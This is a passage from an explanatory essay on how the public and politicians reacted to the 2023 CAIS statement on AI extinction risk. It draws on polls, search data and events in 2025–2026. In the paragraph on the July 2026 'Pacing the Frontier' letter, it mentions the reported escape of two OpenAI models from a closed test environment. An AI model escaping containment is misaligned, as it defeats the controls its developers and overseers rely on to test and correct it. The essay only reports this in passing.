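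Search data suggest that the statement aroused little curiosity. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe it as apparently the most successful attempt so far to get public and media attention for AI risk. Yet they found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. They also tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, and this result helps their case. Search data are also a poor measure of what readers learned, because someone who has just read about extinction risk in the Times has no particular need to search for it.

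Within days, several pollsters asked people whether they agreed with the sentence itself. In YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between June 1 and 5, 55% agreed, 18% disagreed and 27% were not sure. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 adults on June 2 and 3 and estimated that 59% of the population agreed and 26% disagreed. In another 2023 poll, reported in the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 70% of voters agreed.

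These majorities show that people readily accepted the statement, but not that it had persuaded them, because respondents could have been reading it for the first time in the questionnaire. Neither YouGov nor Rethink Priorities published a figure for how many people had heard of the statement or read about it in the Times. Rethink Priorities also warned that people who agreed with it might not support policies that treated AI as seriously as nuclear weapons.

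Rethink Priorities did have a baseline, so its poll comes closest to a test. In mid-April it estimated that 71% of Americans worried about AI's negative effects no more than "a little bit" in their daily lives. In early June the figure was 68%. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50% would mean no difference. Between the two polls, Hinton left Google, Altman testified in the Senate and CAIS released the statement, but these events hardly changed how much people worried. The poll asked about daily worry, though, and someone can come to believe in a distant danger without worrying about it every day.

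The organisation could not make the same comparison for belief in extinction because it had changed the question. In June it asked for a percentage chance by 2100, and the median answer was 15%, although the most common was around 1%. AI Impacts, which reviewed American polls that year, noted that another survey had a median of 1%. It concluded that the answers depend heavily on wording and that people's real estimates must be well below 15%, since they rank several other risks higher.

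British opinion seems to have moved further. YouGov had been asking Britons since 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. That year 5% picked robots or AI, and 7% did in February 2022, but 17% did shortly after the statement. No other cause was chosen more often at the end of those 15 months than at the start. AI was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%), and Britons were no more likely than before to expect extinction in their lifetime. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter all came out during the same period, so the ten-point rise can't be attributed to the statement.

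None of these measurements isolates the article's effect. That would have required comparing people who read it with similar people who did not, or tracing its wording through later coverage.

### The subject in 2025 and 2026

Attention to extinction risk did not rise steadily after 2023. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a newsletter post that included the opening of a 2025 MIT Technology Review article, described people worried about AI as "on the back foot". Commentators were discussing an AI bubble, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Freethink reported that campaigners had begun to talk about national security and misuse instead of extinction.

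The 20 people interviewed for the MIT Technology Review article, including Hinton and Bengio, had not changed their minds about the danger, though most now expected it slightly later. The subject also remained acceptable to discuss. A White House adviser bothered to rebut the idea, which is some support for CAIS's claim.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and that the letter followed the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a closed test environment. The letter had about three times as many signatures as the CAIS statement had at its release in 2023 and, unlike that statement, made a specific request.

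Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September reached far more people. His post passed 100 million views within days. According to Lichtenberg, a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about one million. A view on a social network may mean only that somebody scrolled past, so these figures can't be compared with a newspaper's readership. Lichtenberg's list of earlier warnings leaves out the 2023 statement.

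Politicians reacted more strongly than in 2023. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence. In 2023, Sunak and Jean-Pierre had offered reassurance and general remarks about risk.

Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen to Coxon than to his predecessors because it had turned against data centres early in 2026. He doubts that Coxon's argument was better. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Neither Hinton, when he left Google, nor CAIS had such resentment to draw on.

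He also considers a less flattering explanation, an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. In the account by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the claim need not be false. Some of the coverage on May 30, 2023 may have spread this way, as editors followed other editors. The size of either wave is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

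Poll results changed much less than the politics did. After Coxon's resignation, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a figure two points above the one CAIS had cited in 2023. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but most Americans would apparently have told a pollster that AI threatened humanity both before Roose's article and three years after it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans.
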